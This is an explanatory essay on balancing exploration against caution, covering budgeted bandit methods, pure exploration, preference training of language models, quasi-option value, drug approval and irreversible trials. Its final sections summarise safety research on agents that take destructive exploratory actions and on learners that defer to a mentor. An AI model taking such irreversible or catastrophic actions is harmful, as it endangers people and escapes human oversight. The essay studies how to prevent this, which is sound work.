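3. It adds αβ for every earlier round in which it made the LCB choice, and for every round that will remain after this one.
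4. If the total is positive, it makes the UCB choice. If not, it makes the LCB choice.

Because step 3 counts the remaining rounds, OTO can now take risks whose losses it could offset with safe choices in those rounds. It therefore explores early, when the most rounds remain.

With δ = 0.01, β is 0.41 for both A and B. If α is 0.2, each remaining round adds 0.08 to the budget. A's lower bound is 0.43, so the baseline is 0.35. B's lower bound is 0.19, which is 0.16 below the baseline. With one or two rounds in total, the budget is negative and OTO picks A. With three rounds, the two that remain after the first add 0.165, which is just enough to cover the 0.16 gap, so OTO tries B.

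This trial is a waste, however, because even if B succeeds, its lower bound rises only to 0.24, the budget turns negative, and OTO picks A in both remaining rounds. The budget limits how much exploring can lose but doesn't account for whether there is time to use the result. The Bayesian calculation includes this, so it favors trying B only when there are at least six rounds.

A smaller α makes OTO more cautious. At α = 0.1, it wouldn't try B with fewer than six rounds, which matches the Bayesian answer only by coincidence. At α = 1, it would try B even if there were only one choice to make. At α = 0, OTO is the same as LCB, and as α grows it approaches UCB.

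The main theorem bounds both kinds of regret with high probability. After t rounds, regret against past practice is at most (1 + α)βt if OTO knows the horizon, compared with about βt for LCB alone. Regret against the best option is at most about UCB's own bound plus 12K·ln(K/δ)/(αβ). Halving α therefore tightens the first bound somewhat but doubles the added term in the second. No value of α is best for both, so the user has to decide how much a shortfall against past practice matters.

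### How OTO performed

The first set of simulations had 20 options and 2,000 past records, 200 for each of ten options and none for the other ten. Each familiar option succeeded half the time. In one version, every unfamiliar option succeeded a quarter of the time, so past practice was already as good as possible. In the other, one unfamiliar option succeeded three quarters of the time. Sentenac and colleagues ran each version 200 times, with 200 or 2,000 further choices and α = 0.2.

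| Version | 200 choices | 2,000 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar options best | LCB better | LCB better |
| One unfamiliar option best | LCB better | UCB much better |

Sticking to the familiar options in the second version loses 0.25 successes per choice, or 50 over the short horizon and 500 over the long one. UCB still did worse over the short horizon because it used most of the 200 choices to try ten options it had no data on.

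OTO began like UCB in all four cases. In the three where LCB was better, OTO ran out of budget and then made LCB choices until the end. In the fourth, the budget never ran out and OTO behaved like UCB throughout, with no visible loss from having a budget.

These results are better evidence of OTO's practical value than the theorem is, because the theorem's guarantees are too loose to rule out any outcome at this scale. With 2,000 choices, the limit on regret against past practice is 0.51 per round, but past practice averages only 0.50. The extra term in the other limit is over 51,000 successes, in a test with 2,000 rounds.

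OTO also requires the horizon as an input, and people often don't know it. Sentenac and colleagues therefore assume a horizon of two rounds and double it each time the decision-maker passes it. Each doubling refills the budget and starts another short period of exploration. In the second version with 2,000 choices, OTO still ended up behaving like UCB, but it did somewhat worse along the way because it returned to LCB each time an assumed horizon was about to end.

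A second set of tests used real records of whether people clicked on mobile advertisements. The options were models for predicting clicks, and past practice was the model already in use. Sentenac and colleagues let that model choose 30,000 advertisements, as a company would, and trained new models on the results. On held-out data from the same source, the new models had lower prediction errors than the old one. The best had an error of 0.566, compared with 0.666 for the old model. On a fair sample of advertisements, however, the same new model had an error of 0.640, compared with 0.394 for the old model. More records of the same kind wouldn't have revealed the problem, because they covered only advertisements that the old model had chosen.

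The company in this simulation could find out which model was better only by using them. When one of the new models was better, LCB earned more clicks over 3,000 choices and UCB earned more over 300,000. Sentenac and colleagues could produce a better model only by training it on the original data, which a real company might no longer have. When the old model was the best, LCB earned more over both horizons, though by less over the longer one. OTO with α at 0.3 or 1 came close to the better of the two rules each time. Deploying the model that looked best on past data did worse than the other methods in every case.

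### Testing first and choosing afterwards

Sometimes the decision-maker can test options before their payoffs count. A cosmetics company, for example, tests several formulas for a cream and then sells one of them. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, contrast this with a trial for a severe disease, where the people in the test are also the people who need the cure. The company cares about what they call simple regret, the difference between the best option's average payoff and that of the option finally chosen, so it doesn't mind if a formula does badly in the laboratory.

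The simplest plan is to try every option equally often and then commit to the one with the highest average. Bubeck and colleagues prove that with two options whose success rates differ by Δ, and N trials of each, the expected simple regret (the average shortfall in success rate from committing to the wrong option) is at most Δ·e^(−Δ²N). With rates of 0.8 and 0.6 and 500 trials of each, this bound is less than one billionth. The test produces 100 fewer successes on average than using the better option throughout, but a company with a separate test phase can ignore that loss.

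Someone who does count the successes lost in testing can use the same formula to decide when to stop. If there are T rounds altogether, the total regret is at most

ΔN + (T − 2N)·Δ·e^(−Δ²N).

For success rates of 0.8 and 0.6 and a thousand rounds, the upper bound on total regret is lowest with about 89 trials of each option. With ten times as many rounds, it is lowest with about 149 trials of each, less than twice as many, and the total regret is then at most 35 successes.

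The weakness of this plan, known as explore-then-commit, is that the right amount of testing depends on the gap between the two rates, which isn't known in advance. If the rates were 0.65 and 0.60, someone who stopped testing after 149 trials of each option would have a nearly one in five chance of committing to the worse one for the remaining 9,700 rounds. UCB would keep updating its estimates during those rounds, so it could still switch to the better option.

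It might seem that UCB would also be the best way to run a separate test phase, since it finds good options while losing little. Bubeck and colleagues prove that this isn't so when the test is long. Suppose a testing method keeps its regret over n trials below a constant times some function ε(n), whatever the options' true rates. Then for any set of three or more options that succeed at different rates, none of them always, there is an order of the options in which the expected simple regret is at least

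(Δ/2)·e^(−D·ε(n)),

where Δ is the gap between the best two options and D is another constant. The smaller the losses during the test, the larger this minimum. UCB's regret grows like ln n, so its simple regret can't fall faster than some power of 1/n. With equal testing it falls exponentially.

A good option can start badly. A method with low regret soon cuts back on options that look poor and gives each of them only about ln n of the n trials, so the chance that their records are misleading shrinks slowly as n grows. Equal testing keeps trying the options that look poor. This lowers the total reward for someone who is earning during the trials, but it gives every option a record long enough to trust.

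Bubeck and colleagues stress that this result applies to long tests. They show in theory and in simulations that UCB can lead to a better final choice than equal testing in shorter ones. With 100 options and 1,000 trials, an equal split gives each option only ten trials, and most of the trials go to options that are far from the best. Methods designed to identify the best option do better than either UCB or equal testing. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe one called Successive Rejects, which divides the test into phases and drops an option after each. Its error depends on the sum of 1/Δ² over the inferior options, where Δ is how much worse an option is than the best. An option that is 0.20 worse adds 25 to this sum, while one that is 0.05 worse adds 400, so the number of trials needed depends mostly on the options closest to the best.

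The final choice again involves deciding how cautious to be. When all options have been tested equally, Bubeck and colleagues recommend choosing the one with the highest average. After UCB testing, they recommend choosing the one tested most often. They could prove a much better guarantee for this rule, across all possible success rates, than for choosing the highest average.

In practice the two should seldom differ. UCB always picks the option with the highest upper bound, and trying it tends to lower that bound, so by the end of a long test the upper bounds are roughly equal. An option with a higher average must then have a smaller bonus, which means it has had more trials and has a higher lower bound. If the averages are 0.8 and 0.6 after 10,000 rounds of UCB1, the first option will have had about 9,690 trials and the second about 310. Both upper bounds are about 0.84, and the lower bounds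 are about 0.76 and 0.36.

A decision-maker can therefore be optimistic during the test and cautious at the end without conflict. The caution hardly changes the choice, and after equal testing it doesn't change it at all, because all the margins are the same. LCB makes a difference mainly when the records come from somewhere else, as A's and B's do, or when the test ends too soon. Even after a good test, the winner's average may be a little too high, so a company should shrink it before forecasting sales.

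### Training language models on preferences

Developers of language models face both kinds of choice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people say which of two answers they prefer. The developers fit a reward model to these comparisons and then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. They may have only a fixed set of comparisons, or they may be able to collect new ones during training by asking people to compare the partly trained model's answers.

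UCB and LCB are hard to apply here, because nobody has a practical way to calculate confidence bounds for a large neural network. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, avoid the problem by changing how the developers fit the reward model. Instead of looking only for the reward model that best fits the comparisons, they minimize

misfit − s·w·V,

where V is the value that an ideally trained language model would achieve if the reward model were right, and w is a positive weight. The sign s is +1 if new feedback will come and −1 if the data are fixed.

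Suppose the comparisons include many plain answers but hardly any humorous ones. Two reward models might then fit the data equally well, one rating humor highly and the other rating it poorly. V is larger for the first, because it scores humorous answers above plain ones. With s = +1, the developers get the first reward model, the language model produces more jokes, and people's judgments soon show whether the high rating was right. With s = −1, they get the second, and the language model keeps to plain answers. Comparisons reveal only differences between scores, so a reward model could raise V by adding the same amount to every score. To prevent this, Cen and colleagues fix the average score of some standard set of answers at zero.

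When rewards are a weighted sum of known features, the optimistic version's regret over T rounds of new feedback provably grows roughly in proportion to √T, and the pessimistic version's loss with N fixed comparisons shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. These are the usual rates for optimistic and pessimistic methods that use explicit bounds. In simulations with ten options, the optimistic version had slightly higher regret than plain fitting for about the first 100 rounds of training, then lower regret once it could use what it had learned. The pessimistic version did better than plain fitting on fixed datasets of every size tested. The reported experiments with real language models also show improvements on summaries and multiple-choice science questions.

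A later result suggests that the choice between optimism and pessimism may not matter much. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that developers can use the best-fitting reward model without adjusting it in either direction. Regret then grows only like ln T when new feedback comes in. With fixed data, the number of comparisons needed to bring the loss below ε grows like 1/ε, provided that the data cover the kinds of answers the original model gives.

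Greedy choice usually fails in bandit problems, but here a common feature of the training rescues it. Developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original language model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new probabilities of each answer. With this penalty, the ideal new probability of an answer is proportional to

old probability × e^(η × score),

where η is larger when the penalty is weaker. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no answer can become more than e^η times as likely as before, or less than 1/e^η times as likely. With η = 1, an answer that the original model gave 1 per cent of the time will still appear between 0.37 and 2.7 per cent of the time. An underrated answer therefore keeps appearing and gets further chances, much as varied patients kept an underrated drug in use. On fixed data, the same limits prevent the model from staking everything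 on an answer with a few lucky comparisons.

Wu and colleagues' simulations, with six options and η = 1, support the claim, though optimistic methods had slightly lower regret as the rounds went on. Wu and colleagues also include the penalty in their definition of regret, which compares a method with the best compromise between high scores and closeness to the original model. Giving mediocre answers as often as that compromise requires therefore adds no regret.

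Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, instead measures performance only by whether the reward model ranks the best answer first. By this standard, the total regret of greedy training with new feedback stays below a fixed limit however long training continues. With fixed data, the expected loss shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons, so a constant number of extra comparisons makes it ten times smaller. Under Wu and colleagues' bound, the same reduction would require ten times as many comparisons in total.

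This result is consistent with Bubeck and colleagues' proof that low regret during testing limits the quality of the final choice, because Kang's measure leaves out the answers that people judge during training, some of which are poor. The penalty makes the language model give every answer a steady share of the trials, as equal testing does, so the errors in the ranking shrink exponentially in both cases.

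Kang's proof also assumes that the best answer to every question is better than all the others by some minimum amount, under every reward model the developers might fit. This is plausible for multiple-choice questions but much less so for essays, where changing one word can produce an equally good answer. Choosing the worse of two nearly equal essays would do little harm, but the exponential rate would no longer follow from the proof.

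How far greedy training can replace optimism and pessimism depends mostly on the strength of the penalty. Wu and colleagues' regret bound contains the factor e^η, where a larger η means a weaker penalty. This factor is 2.7 at η = 1 but about 22,000 at η = 10. At η = 10, an answer that the original model gave once in a hundred times could appear only about once in two million. The developers would then have almost no chance of discovering that the reward model had underrated it, so an optimistic adjustment would be useful again.

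## When information arrives by waiting

In a bandit problem the decision-maker learns about an option only by choosing it, so the value of information is a reason to try the unfamiliar one. But information often arrives without anyone trying the option. A government considering damming a valley can wait while biologists find out what lives there. The value of information is then a reason to wait, or to do something reversible in the meantime, because the government can't act on the biologists' findings once it has flooded the valley.

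Suppose the dam would be irreversible and yield $2 million in benefits in its first year. Its later effects are equally likely to be a gain of $8 million or a loss of $10 million, depending on how valuable the wild valley turns out to be. The total is therefore either a gain of $10 million or a loss of $8 million, for an average gain of $1 million.

If biologists will settle the question within a year, the government can wait and build only if the news is good. Waiting gives up the first year's 2 and is worth ½ × 8 + ½ × 0 = 4. If the government would learn nothing by waiting a year, a late dam would be worth ½ × 8 − ½ × 10 = −1, so it would never build after waiting, and building now is better. Now suppose a temporary dam on a side stream would cost 1, do no lasting damage and let the government learn the answer in a year. That trial is worth 4 − 1 = 3.

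| Course | Waiting reveals the answer | Waiting reveals nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 1 | 1 |
| Wait a year | 4 | 0 |
| Run the reversible trial | 3 | 3 |

The trial beats building at once in both cases, and loses only to free information.

When waiting does reveal the answer, building now gains the first year's 2 but risks a loss of 10 that the government could have avoided. If p is the chance of good news, building now is better only if 2 is more than 10 × (1 − p), so p must be above 80 per cent. The later gain of 8 does not affect the comparison because the government collects it either way. The government can therefore ignore how good the good outcome is, whereas the searcher in the Pandora's box problem could ignore how bad the poor prizes were.

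### Quasi-option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced what became known as quasi-option value, and Henry developed it independently the same year. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines it as how much waiting is worth to someone who will use the new information, minus how much it is worth to someone who will decide later using only today's information. For the dam, this is 4 − 0 = 4.

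The amount subtracted can be greater than zero. If the possible later loss were 6 instead of 10, a late dam would be worth ½ × 8 − ½ × 6 = 1 even without any news. Traeger calls this 1 the simple option value, and the quasi-option value would be 4 − 1 = 3. Under his rule, the government should build now only if the project's expected value exceeds their sum. Here building now is worth 3 and the sum is 4, so the government should still wait.

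Writers on finance use "option value" for a different quantity, defined by Dixit and Pindyck. It is the value of the best plan when one can postpone the decision, minus the value of the best plan when the choice is now or never. In the original example, this is 4 − 1 = 3. Two analysts who agree on all the facts could therefore report different option values for the same dam because they define the term differently.

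In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) describe this value as a tax that corrects a calculation that ignores future information. An official who forgets that news is coming compares +1 from building with 0 from waiting, and builds. A tax of 4 on building changes the comparison to −3 against 0. The difference of 3 is the true advantage of waiting. An analyst who has already valued waiting at 4 would count the news twice by also adding the tax.

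Quasi-option value is never negative, for the same reason that free information is never harmful in Good's theorem. But it can be positive even when building now is the better choice. If the dam's first-year benefit were 6, the quasi-option value would still be 4, but building now would be worth 5 and waiting would be worth 4. Fisher and Hanemann say that Freeman (1984), in *The quasi-option value of irreversible development*, missed this distinction and so wrongly concluded that quasi-option value could be negative.

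The OECD's account of cost–benefit analysis lists three necessary conditions: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, adds that some of the possible news must be good and some bad, or it couldn't change the decision. When the news could go either way, the prospect of research is a reason to preserve more now. Graham-Tomasi applies this to tropical forests, and it holds even though the research might find them worth less than people think.

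The argument is weaker when partial development is possible. Graham-Tomasi shows that, without further assumptions, the prospect of better information doesn't always justify developing less today. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, likewise finds that some of the results for all-or-nothing choices need changing in this case.

The case for waiting also depends on how hard the step is to reverse. If the government could remove the dam and restore the valley at a cost of c, building now would be worth 2 + ½ × 8 − ½ × c. This is more than 4, the value of waiting, whenever c is less than 4. Building is then better because the government collects the first year's benefit and can still respond to bad news.

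Doing nothing is not always the reversible choice, either. The OECD notes that spending can be irreversible too, as when a fishing company buys boats that are useless for anything else. A factory deciding whether to install a specialized pollution filter may face an irreversible cost if it acts and irreversible damage if it waits. The prospect of learning more is then both a reason to wait and a reason to act, and the factory can decide only by comparing the sizes of the two possible losses.

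### When only going ahead provides the information

Arrow and Fisher assumed that the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. Freeman pointed out that their conclusion changes if the information comes only from development, and Miller and Lad (1984), in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, made the same point independently. Fisher and Hanemann accept this correction and call the first case independent learning and the second dependent learning.

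Suppose the government could dam 5 per cent of the valley, with 5 per cent of the costs and benefits, and that this would reveal everything. The small dam yields 0.1 in its first year. If the news is good, the government dams the rest and collects the full 8. If it is bad, the government is left with a loss of 0.5. The plan is worth 0.1 + ½ × 8 − ½ × 0.5 = 3.85, compared with 1 for damming the whole valley now and 0 for leaving it alone. Dependent learning can even justify starting a project that looks bad as a whole. If the chance of good news were only 40 per cent, damming the whole valley now would lose 0.8 on average, but the 5 per cent plan would still be worth 3.0.

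The best amount to develop first depends on how quickly development produces information. Freeman assumed, as this example does, that any development is enough to reveal the answer, so the best amount is the smallest possible. If only a complete dam revealed anything, the information would come too late to affect this valley, though it might help with the next one. Between these extremes, the best amount can be substantial. If the chance of learning the answer equalled the share of the valley dammed, so that damming half gave a 50 per cent chance, the best share to start with would be 62.5 per cent, and the plan would be worth about 1.56.

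So dependent learning strengthens the case for an irreversible step under these conditions:

1. The information comes only from taking the step, or would cost much more to get in another way.
2. A part of the step is enough to produce useful information, so that there is still something to decide.
3. Some possible results would lead the decision-maker to continue and others to stop.
4. The expected loss from the part already taken, including what can't be recovered, is smaller than the value of the information.

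Fisher and Hanemann regard the first two as questions of fact. Their example of dependent learning is oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough to sell. But they think most disputes over development are about the value of what would be destroyed. To learn whether a forest's plants have medical uses, someone has to study the plants, and felling the forest doesn't help. If the research costs less than the information is worth, it plays the same role as the temporary dam. Fisher was defending his own theory, and he and Hanemann offer examples rather than a count of cases. Still, someone who wants to justify an irreversible project by what it will teach should be able to say why a study couldn't teach the same thing.

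### Approving a new drug

Drug regulators learn in both ways. They can ask for more tests before approval, but some side effects are too rare for an ordinary test to reliably detect. The final trials for approval in the United States each involve several hundred to 3,000 patients. A side effect that affects one user in 10,000 has a 74 per cent chance of not appearing in a trial of 3,000.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) argue in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is too averse to poorly known risks. They say that if two drugs have the same expected risk, the FDA should prefer the one whose risk is less certain, provided that it can withdraw the drug or doctors can switch patients to another.

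| Rate of side effects | Probability | Once the rate is known |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.050 | Withdraw |
| 5% | 0.050 | Withdraw |
| 1% | 0.178 | Keep |
| 0.1% | 0.722 | Keep |

The average is 1 per cent, so at first the new drug is as risky as an established drug with a known rate of 1 per cent. The regulator withdraws the new drug if its rate turns out to be 5 per cent or more. If its patients then switch to the established drug, the average rate falls to 0.35 per cent. With 100,000 patients a year, either drug harms about 1,000 in the first year, but approving the new drug reduces this to about 350 a year on average after that.

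This argument covers drugs that are equally good for the first patients. A regulator might go further and approve a drug that looks slightly worse, for the sake of later patients. Viscusi and Zeckhauser imagine two patients and an established drug that scores 70 on safety and effectiveness combined. A new drug is equally likely to score 58 or 80, an average of 69. If one patient tries it and the other then takes whichever drug is better, the second patient's expected score is 75 and the average for the pair is 72. (Viscusi and Zeckhauser give 71.5 because they enter the first patient's score as 68.) But the first patient accepts an expected loss for the second's benefit, which medical ethics forbids, and Viscusi and Zeckhauser say that early users must themselves expect to benefit. Under that condition, a regulator can use the value of learning to choose between drugs that look equally good,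 but not to justify approving one that looks worse.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser's evidence that regulators penalize uncertainty is mostly indirect. In an earlier survey by Viscusi, 91 state judges imagined running a drug company and chose between two drugs. The old drug was known to kill one patient in 100,000. The new one had an estimated risk of one in 150,000, though scientists' views ranged from zero to one in 50,000. Fifty-seven per cent of the judges chose the old drug, even though its expected risk was higher. Most of those judges explained that an uncertain drug would expose the company to more liability. That may be a sensible concern for a company, but it is little evidence of how a regulator would choose. Viscusi and Zeckhauser also recall a training course about thirty years earlier, where FDA officials said they didn't want to be responsible for the next thalidomide, the morning-sickness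 drug that caused severe birth defects in Europe.

Randall (2015), in *Ambiguity, learning opportunities and risk-neutral regulation*, replies that it is hard to distinguish a regulator's dislike of uncertainty from its reluctance to approve drugs that may harm too many people. He also argues that the gain comes from being able to switch, not from the uncertainty itself, so a patient who can't switch is no better off with an uncertain drug than with a known one of the same average risk. If the uncertainty is about the drug, he thinks organized testing before release usually resolves it better than leaving patients to find out for themselves. If patients respond differently to the same drug, they benefit from having several approved drugs to try, but this is no reason to relax the standards for approval.

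Viscusi and Zeckhauser answer that further testing is often extremely expensive and that rare risks may show up only in general use. For such risks, approval is a case of dependent learning. Randall's reply works better for common side effects, which a larger trial would catch.

Another objection is that a drug's harms may emerge slowly, or that the drug may be hard to withdraw. Viscusi and Zeckhauser concede that regulators hesitate to admit mistakes and that patients often want to keep a drug they already take. When they wrote, the diabetes drug Avandia was no longer sold in Europe but was still sold in the United States, despite considerable evidence linking it to heart attacks. Of 548 new drugs the FDA approved between 1975 and 1999, 45 later received its most serious type of warning and 16 left the market. Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that a regulator with hardly any withdrawals is almost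 certainly too strict. But few withdrawals could also mean that the regulator is slow to notice harm or act on it.

Delay alone makes the uncertain drug less beneficial, but not a bad choice. In the example with four possible rates, the established drug harms 10,000 people over ten years. The new one harms about 4,150 if the regulator learns its rate and acts after one year, and 8,700 if that takes eight years. Until the regulator acts, users of the new drug face the same average risk as users of the established one.

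Hidden harm is more serious, because it makes the estimate of 1 per cent too low. Suppose the new drug also damages the hearts of 0.8 per cent of its users many years later, and nobody connects the damage to the drug. It then harms 1,800 people in the first year and about 1,070 in each later year, so it is worse than the established drug throughout, even though the regulator withdraws it whenever the visible side effects are too common. A harm like this is less likely to have gone unnoticed in an established drug that has been used for decades. A regulator who allows for that is correcting the estimate of the new drug's risk, not penalizing uncertainty. The size of the correction should depend on how long the drug's effects take to appear and whether doctors would recognize them.

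A regulator can also wait for other countries to try a drug first, which turns dependent learning into independent learning. At least 29 countries had approved the cancer drug Eloxatin before the United States did in 2002. Waiting saves American patients from some bad drugs but delays their access to good ones, and it works only if another country goes first.

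## Trials that cannot be survived or undone

In the earlier bandit examples, a bad trial wasted one round, and later rounds could make up for it. But a patient who has a fatal reaction to a new drug has no later rounds.

Suppose that the first use of the unfamiliar option in the four-round example has a chance q of ending the sequence with no successes, and that later uses are safe. Without this danger, trying the option first was worth 2.433 successes, compared with 2.4 for always choosing the familiar one. Trying it first is now better only if (1 − q) × 2.433 is more than 2.4, so q must be below 1.4 per cent.

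With more rounds the decision-maker can accept a higher risk, but only up to a point, because a longer future increases both the value of the information and the loss from ruin. Even someone who learned the unfamiliar option's exact success rate for free could average at most 0.68 successes a round, compared with 0.6 from the familiar option. The trial is therefore not worthwhile for any number of rounds if q is above 1 − 0.6/0.68, or 11.8 per cent.

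Ruin can also do harm outside the sequence. A failed reactor test, for example, can injure people who had no part in it. Let V be the value of trying the option if it is safe, S the value of staying with the familiar one, and L the number of successes that ruin would cost elsewhere. Trying is better if (1 − q)V − qL is more than S, so the highest acceptable risk is

(V − S) / (V + L).

| Rounds | Stay with familiar option | Try unfamiliar option, if safe | Highest acceptable q, L = 0 | Highest acceptable q, L = 100 |
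|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.400 | 2.433 | 1.4% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 6.000 | 6.369 | 5.8% | 0.35% |
| Very many | 0.60 per round | 0.68 per round | 11.8% | Approaches 11.8% |

With four rounds and L = 100, the limit is about 1 in 3,000. If N other people have used the option without harm, one can be 95 per cent confident only that the risk q is below about 3/N, so it would take about 9,200 safe uses to show that q is below the limit. The decision-maker can't collect this evidence personally, because the first bad result would end the attempt.

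Containment can make a riskier trial acceptable. Suppose q is 1 per cent and a safety measure sometimes turns ruin into an ordinary failure, after which the decision-maker returns to the familiar option. With four rounds and L = 100, the trial is worthwhile only if the measure works more than about 97 per cent of the time.

The limit also rises if the familiar option is dangerous. If staying with it carried a 1 per cent chance of the same ruin, the highest acceptable risk from trying the unfamiliar option would be about 1.03 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent. Anyone who calls a trial too risky therefore also needs to estimate the risk of going without it.

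### Why regret guarantees assume recovery

The guarantees for the UCB rule depend on payoffs staying between 0 and 1. No single choice can then lose more than 1, so a learner with enough rounds can try everything and still do well overall. Problems in which choices change the learner's later situation need a further assumption. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual ones, which are that the learner can get from any situation to any other or that someone periodically resets it to the start. A third approach compares the learner only with what was still possible after its mistakes, so a learner that has ruined everything can still count as successful.

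The "Heaven or Hell" problem illustrates what happens without such assumptions. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. With rewards of 1 and 0, a learner that guesses has an expected regret of about half the number of rounds, and no method can guarantee less. Neither optimism nor pessimism helps, because the two actions look the same.

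Having a safe alternative solves only part of the problem. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a learner that observes each case and then either abstains, receiving a payoff of 0 and learning nothing, or acts, which can gain at most 1 but can lose any amount. Acting has a positive payoff in the most familiar case, and that payoff changes at a limited rate as cases become less familiar.

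A learner that always acts in the first round, however unfamiliar the case is, can have infinite expected regret. Suppose the payoff from acting is 1 minus the case's distance from the familiar one, and the distance is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possible distance adds 1 to the average, so the average distance and the expected loss are both infinite. Standard bandit methods such as UCB take this kind of risk because they begin by trying every option once.

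Their other negative result is about the limits of caution. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds and every case is at a distance of 1,000. Acting might gain 1 at any distance, or it might lose 999 at this distance. A learner that never acts misses a gain of 1,000 in the first situation, and one that acts even once loses at least 999 in the second. If the two situations are equally likely, every method has an expected regret of at least about 500.

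Caution can work between these extremes. Liaw and Plaut's method acts only within a trusted region around the familiar case, and stops acting in parts of that region where the evidence shows harm. The region is larger when there are more rounds, because the learner can make up for larger losses. If the cases come from a fixed distribution, average regret tends to zero. But the regret bound grows exponentially with the number of features that describe a case, so it is mainly useful when cases have few features.

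### Agents that try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a more general result about asymptotically optimal agents. An agent is a program that chooses actions and receives observations and rewards. It is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, it eventually does as well as anything could from its current position. This is a weaker standard than low regret, because an agent stuck in a trap meets it by doing as well as possible inside the trap.

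The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The agent's guarantee covers every computable environment.
2. No course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven Assumption.
3. Recognizable situations keep recurring in which some fixed course of action would have at least a certain chance, ε, of destroying the agent.

Under these assumptions, the agent is destroyed with probability 1. It can escape only if the third assumption fails, meaning that opportunities for destruction stop recurring. In that case, Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated.

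The proof relies on the fact that an agent can never rule out maximal reward from one more attempt. Suppose it has tried some course of action ten times and then stops. Some computable environment matches everything it has seen so far, but in that environment an eleventh attempt would lead to maximal reward forever. An agent with a guarantee for every environment therefore has to make the eleventh attempt, and by the same argument every later one. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, it has a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred attempts and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving a thousand.

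As a child, one of the three wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, though it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out.

"Incapacitated" is a stronger word than the mathematics justifies, because opportunities for destruction might also disappear for other reasons, such as someone fencing off a cliff. Cohen and colleagues accept that the word doesn't suit a chess program that can't destroy itself, but argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability before it had no way to do so. The theorem also gives no deadline, so destruction could be very far off.

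The result is best read as an objection to the guarantee. A Bayesian agent that maximizes its expected reward has no such guarantee and may stop exploring. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that this time never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start is worth 0.5875, on a scale where always choosing the first is worth 0.5. If the second action still gives nothing in round 100, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to 102/103. One more trial would then be worth at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries it again.

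The Gittins index also allows this kind of incomplete learning. When trials can be fatal, an agent must be willing to leave some questions unanswered if it is to survive. That willingness doesn't guarantee safety, because a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior may still try something deadly that it expects to benefit from.

### Learning from a mentor

The decision-maker can avoid dangerous trials if someone else already knows what is safe. In the same paper, Cohen and colleagues describe an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control.

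Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe a pessimistic agent that can defer to a mentor. The agent ranks models of the world by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, β. It then follows the plan with the best worst case among those models. It asks the mentor to act when every plan has a worst case of zero, or when the mentor might do sufficiently better than the agent's best plan.

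Suppose nobody has ever opened a certain valve. One possible model matches the true world exactly, except that all reward ends once someone opens the valve. No observation can refute this model while the valve stays shut. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the model in its set, so opening the valve has a worst case of zero and the agent won't do it. The same reasoning covers dangers that the designers never thought of. For any event in a broad class, the chance that the agent is ever the first to cause it is at most

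(1 − β) / w,

where w is the prior probability of the model in which that event ends all reward. If w is 1 in 100,000, keeping this chance below 1 per cent requires a β of 0.9999999.

This protection has several drawbacks. The agent's calculations are intractable except with very simple sets of models. The protection does not cover disasters that the mentor causes. The theorem also applies to good events, so an agent pessimistic enough never to be the first to release a toxin may also never be the first to cure a disease. The agent can still outperform its mentor in familiar ways. For example, if the mentor picks heads or tails at random and heads gives twice the reward, the agent learns to favor heads.

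*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) measures success by the chance of getting through every round without a catastrophe. This chance is the product of the chances in the separate rounds, so a risk of 0.1 per cent per round leaves only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand rounds. The learner's total extra risk, compared with that of a mentor it can ask for help, must therefore tend to zero. It is not enough for the average loss to do so.

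In general, a learner provably must either keep asking its mentor for help at a steady rate or, in the worst case, almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never causes one. The learner can avoid this choice if the mentor's way of choosing is simple enough to learn under ordinary conditions, and if the learner can assume that an action the mentor considers right in one case is nearly as safe in a similar one. It then asks when no case it has asked about is close enough to the current one, and both the extra risk and the share of rounds with questions tend to zero.

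The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to learners that also have to earn rewards, in settings where actions can have permanent effects. The number of questions grows at most about as fast as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of features that describe a case. Leaving out constants, with one feature and 10,000 rounds, the learner asks in about 10 per cent of rounds. With ten features it asks in 66 per cent, and getting this down to 10 per cent would take 10²² rounds. The method also needs a perfect measure of how similar two cases are. Plaut and colleagues say that it isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with a set of past records could greatly reduce the number of questions.

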